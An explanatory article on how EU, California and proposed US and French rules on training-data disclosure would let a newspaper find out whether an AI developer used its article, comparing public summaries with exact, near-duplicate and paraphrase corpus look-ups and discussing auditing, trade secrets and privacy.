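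The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, left these dates unchanged, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026.

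### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of source, such as research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives almost the same list and names no datasets. Neither list mentions news sites, although a regional newspaper might count as a region-specific portal.

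The developers' argument that this is enough is weak, because the field's instructions call for a list of names and give "example.com" as an example. The law firm Pinsent Masons also reads the form as requiring a list of websites. In the developers' favor, the field's title refers to a "summary" of the domain names, and the Commission's notice refers to a summarized narrative form.

OpenAI is not unusual. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found no provider that had named the specific websites it crawls. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The tracker also cites a press report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

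The researchers grade each summary with the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). An evaluator scores up to 242 items as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, then averages the scores, giving important items more weight. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for the Swiss model Apertus received an A and an A+.

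A high grade means that the developer filled in the form well, but the completed form may still give a rights holder little information. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary for the image model Bria 3.2 an A for usefulness. Its developer says the model was trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little detail about such data. A photographer who reads the summary can't tell whether the training data included her pictures.

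The size bands are also uninformative. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with three billion parameters all fall in the same band of more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

Some answers also depend on what a term in the form means. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model" but did use data from its other products, and names ChatGPT. Both answers can be true if "the AI model" means only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release.

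For checking whether OpenAI collected a single article, the most useful entry in its summary is probably the name of its crawler, GPTBot. The newspaper's web server can log which crawlers request which pages, so the newspaper may be able to see that GPTBot fetched the flood-wall article. That would be good evidence that OpenAI downloaded the page, but not that it kept the page after filtering. According to the AI Accountability Lab, some companies, including Mistral, don't name their crawlers.

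OpenAI also did not say which editions of Common Crawl it used, which matters for the same reason. Common Crawl regularly publishes new editions, each with an index of the web addresses it contains. If OpenAI had named the editions, the newspaper could have looked up its article. A match would again show only that the article was in the source data, and the search would miss a syndicated copy unless the newspaper knew that copy's address.

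### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" behind any generative AI system that Californians can use. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must address twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

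The unit of disclosure is the dataset, but the law doesn't specify its size. In *California's AB 2013*, Tene reads "data" and "datasets" as covering any item used in training, including a single copyrighted work. Even on that reading, a developer owes only a high-level summary, not a list of items. Conventus Law points out that the act doesn't define "high-level" and contains no compliance mechanism.

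The act defines training more broadly than the EU does in one respect, because it includes testing and validation as well as fine-tuning. A benchmark that a developer used only to test its model therefore counts as training data in California. In a dispute about contamination, the same benchmark would not count as part of the training corpus, because the model never learned from it.

Developers' disclosures can be very general. Willison, a software developer, quotes the documentation that Thinking Machines Lab released with Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens. The company states that its datasets include both public-domain content and content that intellectual property law may protect, which would be true of almost any large collection of web pages. Willison doesn't say which law the document is meant to satisfy, but the statement addresses one of the topics California requires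 developers to cover.

Such answers are less of a failure under California's law than under the EU's, because the two laws have different aims. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports that the stated goal of AB 2013 is to help consumers compare AI systems. A good summary could tell a consumer whether a chatbot learned from medical journals or from social media. But the newspaper would get the same answer whether the corpus contained its article once, in many copies or only as a paraphrase.

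xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued, among other things, that the law violated its right to free speech and destroyed its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The page CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group, expected a decision later in 2026 and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

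### Proposals that would answer a question about one work

A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used, and to answer owners who ask about their own works. This would avoid the main weakness of the summaries, because the owner would name the work and the developer would have to search for it. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025.

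The TRAIN Act, a federal bill that Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would use the courts instead. For the flood-wall article, it would work like this:

1. The newspaper declares that it believes in good faith that the developer trained on its work. Its server logs could support this.
2. A court clerk issues a subpoena, an order to produce evidence.
3. The developer hands over copies of the newspaper's works that it used, or records that identify them with certainty.
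4. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that it copied the work, unless it can prove otherwise.

In situation (a), the developer would have to produce the article. In situation (b), a search for the newspaper's domain or for an identical file would find nothing, although the corpus contains most of the article's wording in a syndicated copy. The bill applies to works rather than files, and an edited reprint still contains the newspaper's work. An honest answer should therefore include the reprint, but the bill doesn't specify how closely a text has to match.

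Two European proposals would help rights holders without requiring a look-up first. In a non-binding 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for a presumption that developers used protected works when they fail to meet their transparency duties. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 goes further and would create a presumption of use whenever an indication from a system's development, deployment or output makes that use plausible. The bill must also pass the National Assembly to become law.

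Under the French bill, the newspaper could rely on a recited passage or an entry in its server logs. A positive membership test might also be enough, but the developer would then have to rebut every false positive.

A presumption doesn't remove the need for a membership definition. To rebut the presumption, the developer has to search its corpus and show that the work is absent, and the search has to follow some matching rule. If only an identical file counts as a match, the developer can rebut the presumption in situation (b) by truthfully reporting that it found nothing.

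### What a look-up has to search for

Once a developer has built an index, it can search trillions of tokens for a phrase in a fraction of a second. Infini-gram, a tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues published in 2024, sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the sorted list. The program finds them by checking the middle of the list, narrowing the search to the half where the phrase belongs, and repeating, which takes about 43 steps for 10 trillion positions. At about seven bytes per token, the index for 10 trillion tokens needs 70 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

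OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this kind of index to search the public training data of the OLMo models. It takes a model's answer, finds long passages that also occur word for word in the corpus, and shows the matching documents within seconds. A match shows that the passage was in the corpus, but not that the model learned it from that document.

An exact search for a whole article will usually fail even in situation (a), because of small differences in punctuation and line breaks. Searching for individual sentences works better, but it also returns stock phrases and shared quotations.

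Searching for near-duplicates as well as exact copies takes little extra computation. Suppose the search must report any 50-token passage within five edits of one in the article. The program cuts each of the article's passages into six blocks of eight tokens and ignores the last two tokens. Five edits can damage at most five blocks, so at least one block stays intact in any copy within that limit. The program looks up each block in the exact index and measures the edit distance only where it finds a match. An 800-word article has about 21 passages of 50 tokens, so it needs about 130 look-ups. Blocks that are common phrases add more work because they match many candidates, which the program must then compare.

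Finding paraphrases requires a different index, built from an embedding of every passage in the corpus. Embedding a token takes about two operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about six. A large developer could easily embed its corpus, because doing so with a model of 300 million parameters would take about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a model of 100 billion parameters on the same corpus.

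Deciding which close matches are paraphrases is harder. For every request, a person or another model has to judge perhaps a hundred candidates. Texts with very similar embeddings are often not duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with programming problems. For news, the judge would also have to tell a paraphrase from an independent report of the same event, which may be impossible from the text alone.

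The table shows what the newspaper could learn in each situation. The second column assumes that the developer crawled the pages itself and listed its domains as the EU form requires.

| Situation | EU summary | Exact look-up | Near-duplicate look-up | Paraphrase look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The article, once | The newspaper's domain, if large enough | Yes, if formatting is ignored | Yes | Yes |
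| (b) A syndicated copy | The other newspaper's domain, if large enough | No, or a few sentences | Yes, for the passages with few edits | Yes |
| (c) A paraphrase | The other outlet's domain, if large enough | No | No | Probably |
| (d) Many copies | Some of the domains, but no count | Yes, with a count of exact copies | Yes, with a fuller count | Yes |
| (e) Web search only | Nothing | No | No | No |

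Only the near-duplicate look-up separates the copies in (b) from the paraphrase in (c), and it requires no judgement about meaning. With a look-up for paraphrases, the newspaper would learn more about where its reporting ended up, but the results would also include many pages whose writers took only facts from the newspaper.

### Secrecy, scale and privacy

Developers object to detailed disclosure mainly because the choice of data is part of what they sell. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's lawsuit called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The Commission partly accepts this argument, so its form doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or much detail about licensed data.

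Rights holders reply that this puts developers' interests ahead of their own. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) accuses the Commission of giving in to large technology companies despite the federation's repeated requests for more detail. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers may be reluctant to admit that they all rely on essentially the same public data. If they do rely on the same data, naming the websites would reveal little to competitors. The valuable secrets would be how a developer filters and weights the data, which no summary or look-up has to reveal directly.

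A look-up can still reveal something about how a developer filters its data. A competitor could submit 1,000 random articles from one website, get a yes or no for each, and estimate the share of the site that the developer used to within about three percentage points. Repeating this for many sites would reveal much about the filter. Limiting requests to people who can show they own the works would prevent most of this, though large publishers could still learn how developers treat the publishers' archives.

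The size of a training corpus is a good argument against publishing a list of the works in it, but a weak one against telling owners whether it contains their text. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is equivalent to about nine billion articles, and web pages seldom state reliably who owns the text, so no developer could identify all the owners. An owner who asks supplies the text, and the developer only has to search for it.

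Privacy is a reason to limit what a look-up returns. A corpus contains personal information, so returning whole documents could expose strangers' data, especially if the look-up also covers paraphrases. Returning only the number of matches, their web addresses and the matching passages would reveal much less. The newspaper would still learn whether the copy came from its own site or from a syndication partner.

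### What could an auditor check?

A regulator's auditor with access to the corpus can easily check whether a developer answers look-ups correctly under an exact or near-duplicate rule, if the regulator fixes details such as the passage length, the measure of difference, the tolerance, and the treatment of capitals and punctuation. If the rule allows five edits, for example, the auditor can take passages from the corpus, make up to five random edits in each, and submit them. Every submission must produce a match, so a single miss proves an error.

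A paraphrase rule allows no such proof. The auditor could only estimate how often the developer's judge agrees with people on a labelled sample, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule based on influence would be even harder to check, because the auditor would have to retrain the model without the article and its copies. To find out whether the developer made any of its data from the article, the auditor would need records of how the developer processed the data, and the law would have to require the developer to keep them.

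An identical-file rule is the easiest to satisfy while disclosing little. Developers strip menus, advertisements and formatting from web pages before training, so the cleaned text never matches the file on the newspaper's server. A developer that compares hashes could truthfully answer no to almost every request. Disclosure by domain has a similar weakness, since a developer can stop crawling news sites and take the same articles from Common Crawl. The Commission anticipated one such evasion, and its form forbids developers to split a dataset to bring the parts below the 3% threshold.

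Even a well-designed look-up depends on the developer showing the auditor the corpus it actually used. Thudi and colleagues forged training logs, which is a reason for caution, although they tested the method only on a small image classifier. An auditor could compare the corpus with evidence from outside the company. If the newspaper's logs show that the crawler fetched 5,000 of its articles and the look-up finds none, the developer should have to produce the filtering records that explain why the articles are missing.
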